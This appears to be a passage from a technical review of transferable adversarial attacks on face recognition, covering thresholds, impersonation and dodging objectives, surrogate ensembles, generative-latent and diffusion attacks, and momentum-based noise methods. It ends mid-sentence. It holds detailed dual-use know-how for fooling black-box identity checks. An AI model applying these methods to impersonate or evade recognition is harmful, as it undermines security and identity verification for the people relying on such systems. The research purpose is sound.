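# Transferable attacks on face recognition through identity-insensitive regions and generative latent spaces

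## How face recognition works and what a transferable attack is

Face recognition automatically compares face images to decide whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, payment services use it to confirm a customer's identity, and border agencies use it to match travellers to visa photographs. The best systems rarely fail on ordinary photographs. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) cites a test by the US standards agency NIST in which searches among 12.4 million enrolled faces missed the right person 0.13% of the time.

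An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed on purpose so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. Early attacks on face recognition added faint noise to the whole picture or put a computed pattern on glasses frames. Later attacks change only areas that people rely on little to identify someone, such as hair, headwear or background, or edit the face with a generative model, a network that produces realistic images from compact codes. Some of these images also mislead recognition models that the attacker had no access to while making them. Researchers call this transfer, and it matters because the parameters of commercial systems are secret.

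### From photograph to decision

Before a recognition system compares faces, it detects and aligns them. A detector finds the face and five landmarks: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The system then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until the landmarks match a fixed template, crops it, and resizes the crop to the recognition model's input size, which is 112 by 112 pixels for many models and 160 by 160 for Google's FaceNet. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a rise in FaceNet's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 98.87% to 99.63% when its developers added alignment. Attack papers often skip these steps, but *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing only the face detector could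 cut an attack's success by up to 78%.

The recognition model turns the crop into an embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers. Training pulls embeddings of the same person together and pushes those of different people apart. *ArcFace* (Deng, 2018) introduced a widely used method that assigns each person in the training data a direction in the embedding space. The training objective requires each face's embedding to be closer to that person's direction than to any other by a fixed extra angle.

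Because direction carries the identity, models usually scale every embedding to length one and compare two faces by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Some papers use squared distance instead. For vectors of length one the two measures carry the same information:

$$\|f(a)-f(b)\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(f(a), f(b))$$

Here $f$ is the recognition model and $a$ and $b$ are two images. The robustness benchmark *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives FaceNet a distance threshold of 1.159, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.42.

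In verification, such as unlocking a phone, the system compares two images and accepts them as the same person if their similarity exceeds a threshold. In identification, the system compares one image with a gallery of enrolled people and returns the closest match. Impersonating a chosen person is harder in identification, because that person must score higher than everyone else in the gallery, possibly including the attacker. Most published attacks on face images report verification results, which depend heavily on the threshold.

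### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, an engineer scores every pair in a set of photographs of different people and picks the value that only a chosen share of pairs exceeds. That share is the false acceptance rate (FAR). At a FAR of 0.01, the threshold is the 99th percentile of these scores, so about 1,250 of the 124,750 pairs from 500 photographs would pass. A lower FAR means a higher threshold, which makes it harder to impersonate someone and easier to avoid being matched to one's own photographs.

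The threshold also depends on how many comparisons the system makes, because each one is another chance of a false match. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, measured this on the recognition model IR152. To hold the FAR at 1%, the threshold had to rise from 0.228 with one reference photograph to 0.322 with nine, when matching any one of the nine was enough.

Some papers do not fix a FAR. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao et al., 2021) used the threshold for each model that classified the most pairs correctly on LFW, a public set of 6,000 labelled pairs. The paper's success rates are therefore not directly comparable with rates at a FAR of 0.01.

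Much of the later literature tests on the same four models, with the same thresholds for a FAR of 0.01: IR152 (0.167) and IRSE50 (0.241), which are deep residual networks; MobileFace (0.302), a small network meant for phones; and FaceNet (0.409). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), whose attack *Adv-Diffusion* is built on a diffusion model, list these thresholds and credit them to Adv-Makeup, an earlier attack that hides its changes in eye make-up. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced them to code from July 2021. Ten of the thirteen methods they surveyed used these thresholds, and no paper in the citation chain explained where the thresholds came from.

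On aligned crops, the values gave a real FAR of 0.8 to 2.0%, close to the intended 1%. But many attack papers shrink the whole photograph to the model's input size without aligning it, and on such images the real FAR was 2.3 to 5.4%. Whole photographs share framing and background, so the embeddings of different people are more alike. Parlayıcı and colleagues made this measurement on photographs without identity labels. When they repeated it on a labelled set with one photograph per person, the gap was wider, with a real FAR of 0.5 to 2.0% on aligned crops and 1.5 to 8.9% on whole images.

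A threshold that is too low makes impersonation attacks look more successful than they are, and dodging attacks less so. When Parlayıcı and colleagues reran two make-up attacks with corrected thresholds, impersonation success fell from 30.2% to 14.1% for AMT-GAN and from 31.6% to 14.7% for DiffAM. Published impersonation rates based on whole photographs and the inherited thresholds are probably too high, in some cases about double the corrected rate.

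### Impersonation and dodging

Impersonation makes a model match one person's image to another chosen person. Dodging stops a model from matching a person's image to that same person. Let $x$ be the original photograph, $x'$ the altered one, $x_t$ a photograph of the person to impersonate, and $x_r$ another photograph of the person in $x$. The attacker solves one of two problems:

$$\text{impersonation:}\quad \max_{x' \in C}\ \cos(f(x'), f(x_t))$$

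$$\text{dodging:}\quad \min_{x' \in C}\ \cos(f(x'), f(x_r))$$

Impersonation succeeds when the similarity rises above the threshold, and dodging succeeds when it falls below. The attacker permits only images in the set $C$, which in the classic noise attack holds every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small amount, often 8 out of 255. The attacker computes how a slight change in each pixel would affect the similarity (the gradient), then changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the similarity for impersonation or lowers it for dodging. If the result is outside $C$, the attacker moves it back in, then repeats the process.

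Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as generally harder than dodging. Impersonation has to move the embedding into one small region of the space, while dodging only has to move it away from one. But a successful impersonation does not always achieve dodging, because an altered photograph can score above the threshold for both the chosen person and the original person. A system that searches for either will then find it. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) therefore add a penalty in *Adv-TGD*, a diffusion-based impersonation attack, when the altered image stays too similar to its source. In their test on IR152, removing the penalty also lowered impersonation success from 91.0% to 84.6%.

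### Surrogate models and the leave-one-out test

Computing the gradient requires access to the model's parameters. An attacker who has this access is in the white-box setting. An attacker without it, in the black-box setting, can compute the attack on a surrogate model whose parameters are available, then try the finished image on the target model. This can fail because the optimisation exploits whatever works on the surrogate, including quirks that no other model shares. Xiao and colleagues optimised the pixels of a glasses-frame patch to impersonate a chosen person on an ArcFace model. The attack succeeded on that model for every pair they tried, but on FaceNet it succeeded for only 27% of the same pairs.

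A common remedy is to attack several surrogates at once, since a change that misleads all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. The attacker can average the similarities, but an average can look good while one model still refuses the match. Ahmadieh and Karimian use a loss that takes each model's threshold into account:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\ \tau_k + \Delta - s_k)$$

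For surrogate $k$, $s_k$ is the similarity to the target person, $\tau_k$ is the match threshold and $\Delta$ is a small safety margin. Once $s_k$ reaches $\tau_k + \Delta$, that surrogate's term drops to zero and further optimisation targets the other surrogates.

In the standard transfer test, researchers build the attack on three of the four models and test it on the fourth, then repeat the process with each of the other three as the target. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 source photographs of different people from each of two public datasets, CelebA-HQ (celebrities) and FFHQ (portraits from Flickr). They divided the sources into five groups of 200 and assigned each group one person to impersonate. Ahmadieh and Karimian used the same design in 2026, and *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2023) adds results at the stricter FAR of 0.001.

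In the CelebA-HQ test of Liu and colleagues, 14.84% of unaltered photographs already matched the assigned person on MobileFace and 0.80% did on FaceNet, against a nominal 1%. The thresholds explain part of this, and the use of only five people to impersonate may explain more, because a single face that resembles many others can shift the whole rate. A success rate on MobileFace should therefore be compared with the rate for unaltered images. The models are also old, dating from 2016 to 2019, so success on the fourth model is evidence of transfer within a small and familiar group. Several papers therefore also test commercial services such as Face++, though they often report only the confidence scores that the service returns.

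### A worked example

Suppose an attacker edits a photograph of person A to impersonate person B, with IRSE50, IR152 and MobileFace as surrogates and FaceNet as the target. The similarity scores below are invented. The published thresholds are the four inherited values, and the whole-image thresholds are those Parlayıcı and colleagues calibrated for unaligned photographs.

| Model | Similarity to B before the edit | After the edit | Published threshold | Match? | Whole-image threshold | Match? |
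|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 (surrogate) | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.241 | yes | 0.311 | no |
| IR152 (surrogate) | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.167 | yes | 0.202 | no |
| MobileFace (surrogate) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.302 | yes | 0.402 | no |
| FaceNet (target) | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.409 | no | 0.483 | no |

At the published thresholds, the edit works on all three surrogates but fails to transfer to FaceNet, which rejects the match despite giving it the highest score of the four models. IR152 gives the lowest score and still accepts the match. The scales differ because FaceNet's scores for pairs of different people spread more than twice as widely as IR152's, so 0.36 on FaceNet is less unusual than it looks. If the attacker fed the models whole photographs, the edit would also fail on the three white-box surrogates at correctly calibrated thresholds.

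The same image can fail at dodging. If it scores 0.45 on IRSE50 against another photograph of A, IRSE50 matches it to both people.

### Limiting where and how the image may change

The attacks on identity-insensitive regions and latent spaces differ from noise attacks mainly in the set $C$. A binary mask $M$, with the value 1 where pixels may change and 0 elsewhere, limits the location:

$$x' \odot (1-M) = x \odot (1-M)$$

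The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the equation requires every pixel outside the mask to keep its original value and allows any colour inside it. The mask may outline a pair of glasses, a rectangle on the forehead or everything except the central face. Attack papers commonly treat the eyes, nose and mouth as identity-sensitive because people rely on them to recognise faces. Recognition models also use information from elsewhere in the image, as Liu and colleagues point out, so an attack can exploit the hair or background.

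A generator $G$, which turns a code $z$ into an image, limits what the changed pixels may look like:

$$x' \odot M = G(z) \odot M$$

The attacker now searches over codes instead of pixels, using gradients of the similarity score backpropagated through the recognition model and the generator. If the generator was trained on photographs of faces, the patch has to consist of face-like features. Xiao and colleagues reasoned that different recognition models respond to such features in related ways, whereas their responses to arbitrary pixel patterns can diverge. But a generator that is too limited may be unable to produce an image that misleads even the surrogate, so the code space has to allow enough variation for the attack to work while keeping the result face-like.

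### StyleGAN's code spaces

Many of these attacks use StyleGAN, a face generator that Karras, Laine and Aila published in 2019. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), meaning that it was trained against a second network that learned to tell generated images from real ones. Attackers can edit a face in several of StyleGAN's latent spaces. The Z space contains the raw input, a vector of 512 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. A small network maps this vector to another 512-number vector in the W space, where attributes such as age or smile are easier to change separately. The generator then feeds the W vector into all its layers, of which there are 18 for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Early layers control pose and face shape, and later ones control colour and texture. The W+ space allows a different vector for each layer, for a total of 9,216 numbers across 18 layers.

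The choice of latent space greatly affects whether an attack succeeds. When Xiao and colleagues searched for glasses-frame patches in Z, their attack succeeded on the surrogate itself for only 42% of CelebA-HQ pairs, compared with all of them in W+.

To edit a real photograph, the attacker first needs a code that reproduces it. Finding one is called GAN inversion:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\ d(G(w), x)$$

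The distance $d$ usually combines differences in pixels and in the features that an image network computes. One can find the code by gradient search for each photograph or train an encoder to predict it in one pass, which is faster but usually less exact. W+ gives closer reconstructions than W, but its codes can lie far from any that StyleGAN's own mapping network would produce, and edits to them are less predictable. Inversion can also lose an earring, the background or some of the likeness. Part of the drop in similarity in a dodging test may therefore come from poor reconstruction, so the similarity of the reconstructed but unedited face is a useful control.

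### Latent diffusion models

A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, generates images by removing noise step by step, and it does so in a compressed space. An encoder $E$ first turns the photograph into a latent $z_0 = E(x)$, a grid one eighth as wide and as high as the image. In the set-up of Ahmadieh and Karimian, a picture of 768 by 768 pixels becomes a grid of 96 by 96. Noising then mixes the latent with random noise $\epsilon$:

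$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero and less of the photograph remains. A trained network, the denoiser, predicts the noise in $z_t$, optionally with a text or an image as guidance. Subtracting the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$ gives an estimate of the clean latent:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

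In ordinary generation, the model takes only a small step towards this estimate, predicts the noise again, and repeats this until no noise is left. A decoder $D$ turns the final latent back into pixels.

An attacker can intervene during the denoising. The estimate $\hat z_0$ is available at every step, so Liu and colleagues decode it, measure its similarity to the target person on the surrogates, and use the gradient to adjust the latent before the next step. Ahmadieh and Karimian instead train a small set of extra weights inside the denoiser for each pair of people, always at one fixed noise level. More noise allows the result to differ more from the photograph, because the denoiser has to regenerate whatever the noise has erased.

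The diffusion latent keeps the layout of the image, so a mask can select regions of it directly. Ahmadieh and Karimian use the edited latent inside a soft mask and keep the original latent outside it, then decode the result. Their mask covers the face rather than the hair or background. A StyleGAN code has no such layout, and changing one number in it can alter the entire image.

### Measuring success and image quality

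The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of altered images that produce the decision the attacker wants. For impersonation over $N$ pairs it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\cos(f(x'_i), f(x_{t,i})) > \tau\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For dodging the inequality points the other way. ASR records only which side of the threshold each score falls on. In the worked example, an improvement on FaceNet from 0.36 to 0.40 would leave it unchanged, and a further 0.01 would turn the failure into a success. Parlayıcı and colleagues recommend reporting changes in the similarity itself as well, since these do not depend on the threshold and do not flatten out when success is near 0 or 100%.

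Most papers report three measures of image quality. Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses an image classifier to extract features from a set of altered images and a set of real ones, then compares the statistics of those features. A lower FID is better. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses in decibels the average squared pixel difference between an altered image and its original, and higher is better. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows of the two images and equals 1 when they are identical.

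None of these metrics measures whether a human still sees the same person. FID doesn't compare an altered image with its original, so sharp photographs of strangers could score well. PSNR and SSIM do, but they give a patch of wall the same weight as an eye, so a new background colour can lower the score more than a reshaped jaw. Ahmadieh and Karimian report an SSIM of 0.981, the highest in their comparison, for an attack that alters the jawline, eye shape and skin texture to match another person. The metrics can also rank the same method differently. In the CelebA-HQ comparison by Liu and colleagues, AMT-GAN has the second-best FID of the methods listed but the worst PSNR and SSIM.

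A study with human viewers could fill the gap if viewers were asked whether the altered face still looks like the person in the source photograph. Liu and colleagues showed 27 participants 40 sets of images, each with a source photograph and three altered versions, and asked them to pick the best version by its quality and by whether it seemed tampered with. Their own method won 65.6% of the votes, but they did not ask participants about resemblance to the source.

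## Which parts of an image face recognition models use

Attacks on hair, headwear or background assume that identity lies mainly in the eyes, nose and mouth. This assumption combines three claims: people rely on these features, a given recognition model relies on them, and all models rely on them alike. The parts of the image that people rely on determine whether a viewer still sees the same person after the alteration. The parts that the surrogate model relies on limit how far an alteration can move its embedding, and agreement between models determines how much of that movement carries over to the target model.

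### What people rely on

Hair affects how people recognise faces. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The modulatory effects of facial cues and familiarity in face recognition*, tracked the eyes of 31 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The participants looked longest at the eyes, nose and mouth, but a different hairstyle or hair colour still slowed their answers, without measurably changing their accuracy. In a separate memory test, changes of hairstyle affected accuracy for unfamiliar faces but not for celebrities.

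Toseeb, Keeble and Bryant (2012), in *The Significance of Hair for Face Recognition*, asked people to memorise 12 women's faces, some with hair and some cropped to the inner face, and then to pick them out from 24. Participants did equally well with and without hair, as long as each face appeared the same way both times. They did much worse when the experimenters added or removed the hair between the two viewings. The inner face was therefore enough for the task, but participants had taken in the hair as well.

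The usual list of identity-sensitive features is also open to question. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (Li and Shao, 2025) cites a 1977 psychology study that ranked the forehead as the most important feature to people, followed by the eyes, mouth, chin and nose. By that ranking, a printed forehead patch covers the most important feature, while attack papers usually protect the least important one, the nose.

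### Covering parts of the face

The simplest way to find out what a model relies on is to cover a region and measure the effect. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, took 1,000 pairs of CelebA photographs, each showing two different people. They blacked out the same region in both photographs and computed the similarity on MobileFace:

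$$\cos\big(f(x_i \odot (1-m)),\ f(x_j \odot (1-m))\big)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 in the covered region and 0 elsewhere. Masks over the eyes and nose made different people look much more alike to the model, while masks over the mouth or cheeks had less effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that recognition models tell people apart by a small part of the face, though they tested only one model here and show the shifts as histograms rather than averages. Part of the increase in similarity may also come from the mask itself, because it adds the same black shape in the same place to both images.

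Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) controlled for this in *Understanding of facial features in face perception* by putting masks of the same size in random places. They trained a ResNet-101 network on photographs of 512 people, then covered one feature at a time in new photographs of the same people. Each mask blacked out 800 of the image's 12,544 pixels, or 400 for the eyebrows. The table gives averages over three datasets.

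| Covered region | Fall in accuracy from 86.5% (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Eyebrows | 43.0 |
| Eyes | 30.1 |
| Mouth | 20.3 |
| Nose | 14.5 |
| Random position | 6.0 |
| All four features | 77.8 |

Some of the random masks must have landed on a feature, so covering a same-sized patch of hair or background probably causes a drop of even less than 6 points. This network therefore gets most of its identity information from the central features.

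Part of the 43-point fall from blacking out the eyebrows may be a reaction to the black bar above the eyes, which did not appear in the network's training data. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the features instead, the eyebrows mattered least of the four, even at the strongest blur, so the network evidently did not need their fine detail. An attacker who alters a region without blanking it out could see a quite different effect.

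Dividing the face into regions also leaves out the distances between them. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) changed the spacing of the features or replaced the eyes or mouth with another person's. In both networks they tested, changing the spacing altered the representation more than replacing features did.

### Gradient heatmaps

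A heatmap estimates the importance of each region from gradients, without covering anything. Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, computed one on FaceNet to decide where digital make-up would best hide a person's identity. They used three photographs: $a$, the one to alter; $p$, another photograph of the same person; and $n$, a photograph of someone else. The loss was

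$$L = \max\big(0,\ \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2 - \|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 + 0.8\big)$$

The loss falls as the embedding of $a$ moves away from the person's own and towards the stranger's. The regions of $a$ whose pixels have the strongest gradients, such as the nose or cheeks, count as important. The researchers added make-up to the most important region, recomputed the heatmap and repeated this until FaceNet no longer recognised the person.

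They then tested the digital images on an ArcFace model that was not used in the search, and it failed to recognise any of the 20 participants. It recognised all 20 with randomly chosen make-up, although this make-up was slightly more intense on average (2.85 against 2.64 on a colourfulness scale). The regions identified from FaceNet's gradients therefore seem to be important for ArcFace too. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of location, because the search also kept adding make-up until FaceNet failed, and the random make-up was not selected this way.

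Heatmaps and masking can give different results for the same network. Zhang and colleagues also computed heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a network's last convolutional layer to highlight the regions behind a decision. Removing the eyebrows did the most damage, but they had the lowest average weight, at 60 to 64 on a scale from 0 to 255, compared with 68 to 75 for the other three features. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it is a better guide to faint noise than to a patch that replaces a region completely.

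### Whether all models rely on the same regions

Li and Shao compared several recognition models on the same face. For each model, they took the gradient of the cosine similarity with respect to the feature maps in a middle layer. Feature maps are grids of intermediate values that roughly keep the layout of the image, so the gradients can be enlarged and laid over the photograph. The highlighted areas differed from model to model. Li and Shao conclude that each model has its own decisive features, which contribute most to the match, and its own auxiliary features, and that the models do not rank features as humans do.

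Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) had reported a similar pattern in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition*, the first version of the RobFR benchmark. Their Grad-CAM maps differed between face models, whereas maps for ordinary image classifiers generally highlight similar regions. Both papers support the point with example images, but neither measures how much the maps overlap across many faces. Li and Shao also had to choose a different layer in each network, which alone could make the maps differ.

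The masking results, by contrast, suggest that models agree on which feature matters most. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with two other architectures, VGG16 and ResNet-50, and with the CosFace and ArcFace training losses, and the eyebrows were again the most important feature. The two findings are compatible if models agree on which features matter on average but differ on which ones determine the match for a particular photograph. An attack is usually computed for one photograph, so these differences could limit transfer even when models agree on average.

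Agreement between models seems to depend heavily on architecture, judging by how often attacks transfer. Li and Shao tested four models with the same architecture, IResNet50, but different training losses. A standard noise attack computed on any one of them achieved dodging on each of the others at least 90% of the time. Among four public models of more varied design, the rate ranged from 45% to 96%. The highest rate was for attacks computed on SphereFace and tested on CosFace, and Yang and colleagues list the same 20-layer architecture for both.

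### Attacks that spread across the face

If each model has its own preferred features, an attack computed on one surrogate will concentrate on the wrong ones for other models. Landmark-guided cutout, which Yang and colleagues introduced, counters this by hiding some prominent features from the surrogate at every step. The method picks four facial landmarks at random, covers a square of 7 by 7 pixels around each, and computes the gradient on the covered image. For dodging, one step is

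$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \cos\big(f(B_t \odot x_t),\ f(x_r)\big)\Big)$$

where $B_t$ is 0 inside the squares and 1 elsewhere, $\alpha$ is the step size, and clip keeps the total change within the permitted limit. The squares move at every step and do not appear in the finished image. Because the surrogate can't use whatever lies under them, the gradient has to work through other parts of the face.

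Yang and colleagues used each of 15 models in turn as the surrogate and tested the attack on the other 14. The attack transferred better with landmark-guided cutout than with no cutout or with cutout that covered the same total area in random places, so hiding the prominent features in particular seems to help. Squares that were too large or too numerous made the results worse.

Li and Shao object that a face with holes in it is an unnatural input, and that gradients computed on it may say little about how other models treat the intact face. Their Attention-aggregated Attack (AAA) uses noise to shift the surrogate's reliance instead. It begins with an ordinary dodging or impersonation attack, using the momentum iterative method (MIM), which carries over part of each step's direction into the next. As the noise weakens the features that the surrogate relies on most, the gradients move to others.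 AAA records the mid-layer gradients at each of $N$ steps and adds them up:

$$I = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial \cos(f(x_k), f(x_r))}{\partial h(x_k)}$$

Here $h(x_k)$ stands for the mid-layer feature maps of the image at step $k$. The attack then starts again from the original photograph. For dodging, it minimises

$$L(x') = \sum I \odot h(x')$$

which weakens every feature that supported the match at any point in the first stage. MIM follows only the current gradient, so it can stop working on a feature once the gradient has moved elsewhere. AAA keeps the sum fixed and goes on attacking all of them.

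Li and Shao tested this on 3,000 pairs of LFW photographs, changing each pixel by at most 8 out of 255. The first two columns below are averages over the twelve surrogate-target combinations of FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace, calculated from Li and Shao's figures. The last column shows a single combination with poor transfer. Random resizing is a general technique that computes each gradient on a randomly resized copy of the image.

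| Attack | Dodging, average ASR (%) | Impersonation, average ASR (%) | Dodging, FaceNet to ArcFace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 70.2 | 48.3 | 45.4 |
| MIM with landmark-guided cutout | 71.9 | 49.6 | 46.1 |
| MIM with random resizing | 74.7 | 52.1 | 51.9 |
| AAA | 75.9 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| AAA with random resizing | 81.3 | 57.7 | 67.7 |

Landmark-guided cutout added less than 2 points to MIM, and AAA added about 5. Random resizing added almost as much as AAA, although it assumes nothing about facial features. Better transfer is therefore weak evidence that AAA works for the reason Li and Shao give, since anything that keeps an attack from overfitting to one surrogate may improve transfer. Combining AAA with resizing worked better than either alone, which suggests that their effects do not fully overlap.

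AAA also helped when the attacker had several surrogates. With three surrogates and the permitted change per pixel halved, average dodging success on six unseen models was 62.5% with AAA, compared with 57.4% for MIM.

### Hair, headwear and background

Alignment and cropping remove much of the hair and background before the image reaches the model, but far from all of it. Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, measured how much of the standard 112-by-112 crop is hair. The most common share was 40 to 50% in police photographs of white women and below 20% for men.

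Bhatta and colleagues then compared ArcFace's similarity scores for pairs with different kinds of hair. Among pairs of different people, two bald men scored highest on average, and a bald man paired with one who was not bald scored lowest. A bearded face paired with a clean-shaven one also scored lower than two bearded or two clean-shaven faces, including when both photographs showed the same man. Scores fell in the same way for women when one photograph showed a lot of hair and the other showed little. *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* (2023) found that the false match rates of ArcFace and AdaFace, another widely used recognition model, varied considerably with facial hairstyle.

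To estimate the size of the effect, Bhatta and colleagues examined why pairs of different women have more false matches than pairs of different men, a known disparity that arises because the women's pairs tend to get higher similarity scores. They expressed the gap as d-prime, the difference between the two average scores in standard deviations. They then removed bald and bearded men and kept only women and men whose hair covered nearly the same pixels.

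| Photographs | Gap on ArcFace before matching hair | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| African-American, police photographs | 0.509 | 0.129 |
| White, police photographs | 0.246 | 0.185 |
| White, the researchers' own photographs | 0.224 | 0.061 |

Random subsets of the same size did not shrink the gap in this way. On a second model, matching for hair closed 61 to 89% of the gap. Hair can thus shift scores by a few tenths of a standard deviation across a population. But long hair hides parts of the face and a beard covers the skin around the mouth, so the study doesn't show how much of the shift comes from the hair itself and how much from the face underneath it.

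Training encourages recognition models to ignore hair, because photographs of one person with different haircuts must get similar embeddings. *Head Similarity* (2026) reports that such models often cluster images of the same person's head together even when its appearance varies considerably. General image models are not trained this way. *Mixed-Modality Dual Face-Hair Retrieval* (2026) plotted embeddings of 30 people from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When each person kept one hairstyle, the embeddings formed a separate cluster for each person. When hairstyles varied, each person's embeddings were more spread out, and clusters of different people with similar hair sometimes merged.

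There is much less evidence on headwear. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022), a review, found no studies of how head coverings affect recognition. It predicts that a covering will hardly affect recognition if it hides only hair, but will worsen it if it hides the eyebrows or cheeks or casts a dark shadow on the face.

Background seems mainly to hinder face recognition models. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) varied the size of the crop around LFW faces and found that these models often became much less accurate when the crop included more background. General-purpose image models did best with some of the surroundings included. The high false acceptance rates that Parlayıcı and colleagues measured on whole photographs fit this pattern. An attack on the background therefore has more background to exploit in papers that skip alignment than in a system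 that crops tightly.

### Two opposing predictions

One prediction is that alterations to weakly used regions should transfer poorly, because they barely move any model's embedding. The opposite prediction is that they should transfer well, because they do not depend on the features one particular model prefers. A simple approximation shows how the two are related. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel in a region $R$ by at most $\epsilon$ and wants to raise the similarity. Let $g^S_i$ and $g^T_i$ be the gradients of the similarity at pixel $i$ on the surrogate and on the target. For small changes, the best attack on the surrogate raises the two similarities by about

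$$\Delta_S \approx \epsilon \sum_{i \in R} |g^S_i| \qquad\qquad \Delta_T \approx \epsilon \sum_{i \in R} g^T_i\,\mathrm{sign}(g^S_i)$$

The increase in the target's similarity score depends on how large the target's gradients are in the edited region and how often their signs agree with the surrogate's. The pessimistic prediction is about the size of the gradients and the optimistic one is about agreement, so both can be right. In an invented example, an edit to the eyes raises similarity by 0.40 on the surrogate, and half of that increase carries over to the target. A background edit raises it by 0.12, and 90% carries over. The target's score then rises by 0.20 for the eyes and about 0.11 for the background. If a match requires a rise of 0.15, the background edit fails even though a larger share of its increase carried over.

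The masking experiments support the pessimistic prediction. Random masks lowered the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' network by 6 points, while masking the central features lowered it by 14.5 to 43 points. In Chen and colleagues' test, the cheeks mattered less than the eyes and nose. The make-up study also supports the prediction, because random make-up never prevented a match in its digital test. But these results compare regions of similar size or alterations of similar strength. A background can cover far more pixels than a pair of eyes, and a patch or a generated hairstyle can change pixels far more than faint noise does. Either the larger area or the stronger change could make up for weak gradients, and the approximation above no longer holds for changes that large.

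Landmark-guided cutout and AAA provide the main support for the optimistic prediction. Both improved transfer by making the attack depend less on the features the surrogate relies on most. The support is indirect, because both attacks still alter the whole image, including the eyes, nose and mouth. They show that spreading an attack more widely helps, but they don't test whether it helps to leave the central features unaltered.

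A direct test would separately change the central features and an equally large outer area by the same amount, then measure the shift in similarity on both the surrogate and target models. None of these studies did that, but the mask ablation in Adv-Diffusion, which varies the region a diffusion model may edit, comes closer.

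## Pixel noise as the baseline, and the effect of image preprocessing

Pixel noise is the baseline for judging whether an attack transfers better or worse when it is limited to one region or to a generator's images. It has neither limit and may change every pixel, including those of the eyes and mouth, but only by a small amount.

### Momentum and input diversity

The momentum iterative method (MIM), which dates from 2018, replaces the current gradient of the plain iterative attack with a running sum:

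$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla L(x_k)}{\|\nabla L(x_k)\|}, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})\big)$$

For impersonation, $L$ is the distance to the target person's embedding, and $\mu$ sets how much of the past direction carries over. The steadier direction makes the attack less likely to settle on noise that fools only the surrogate. Input diversity, which followed in 2019, applies random resizing and similar changes, such as shifts and rotations, so the noise has to work on many versions of the same face.

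In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, Zhong and Deng (2020) added these techniques one at a time. They also introduced DFANet, which switches off a random share of the surrogate's convolutional outputs at every step, so each gradient comes from a slightly different network. They attempted impersonation on 10,000 pairs, with a noise limit of 10 out of 255 and a FAR of 0.001. The table gives success rates averaged over twelve surrogate-target combinations, calculated from their figures.

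| Attack | Models with different training data (%) | Models with different architectures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative noise | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| With momentum | 39.1 | 37.1 |
| With momentum and input diversity | 78.7 | 81.9 |
| With momentum, input diversity and DFANet | 88.3 | 88.5 |

Zhong and Deng also tracked the distance to the target person's embedding during the attack. Input diversity and DFANet left a larger distance on the surrogate but a smaller one on the other models, as one would expect if they reduce overfitting. However, the high rates come from a favourable setting, because Zhong and Deng trained all the models themselves and the models in each column differ in only one respect.

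### Diverse Parameters Augmentation

DFANet varies the surrogate without changing its underlying weights. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Diverse Parameters Augmentation (DPA), which retrains the surrogate and keeps copies from different stages of training.

Developers train a recognition model with a classification layer, the head, and usually publish only the rest of the network, the backbone. DPA therefore does two training runs with new random heads, one starting from the published backbone and the other from a random backbone of the same architecture. Each run lasts 35 epochs, or passes through the training data. DPA saves the backbone after the first epoch, every five epochs after that, and at the end. Together with the published model, the saved backbones make 17 surrogates.

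The attack then minimises the average distance to the target person over all $n$ surrogates:

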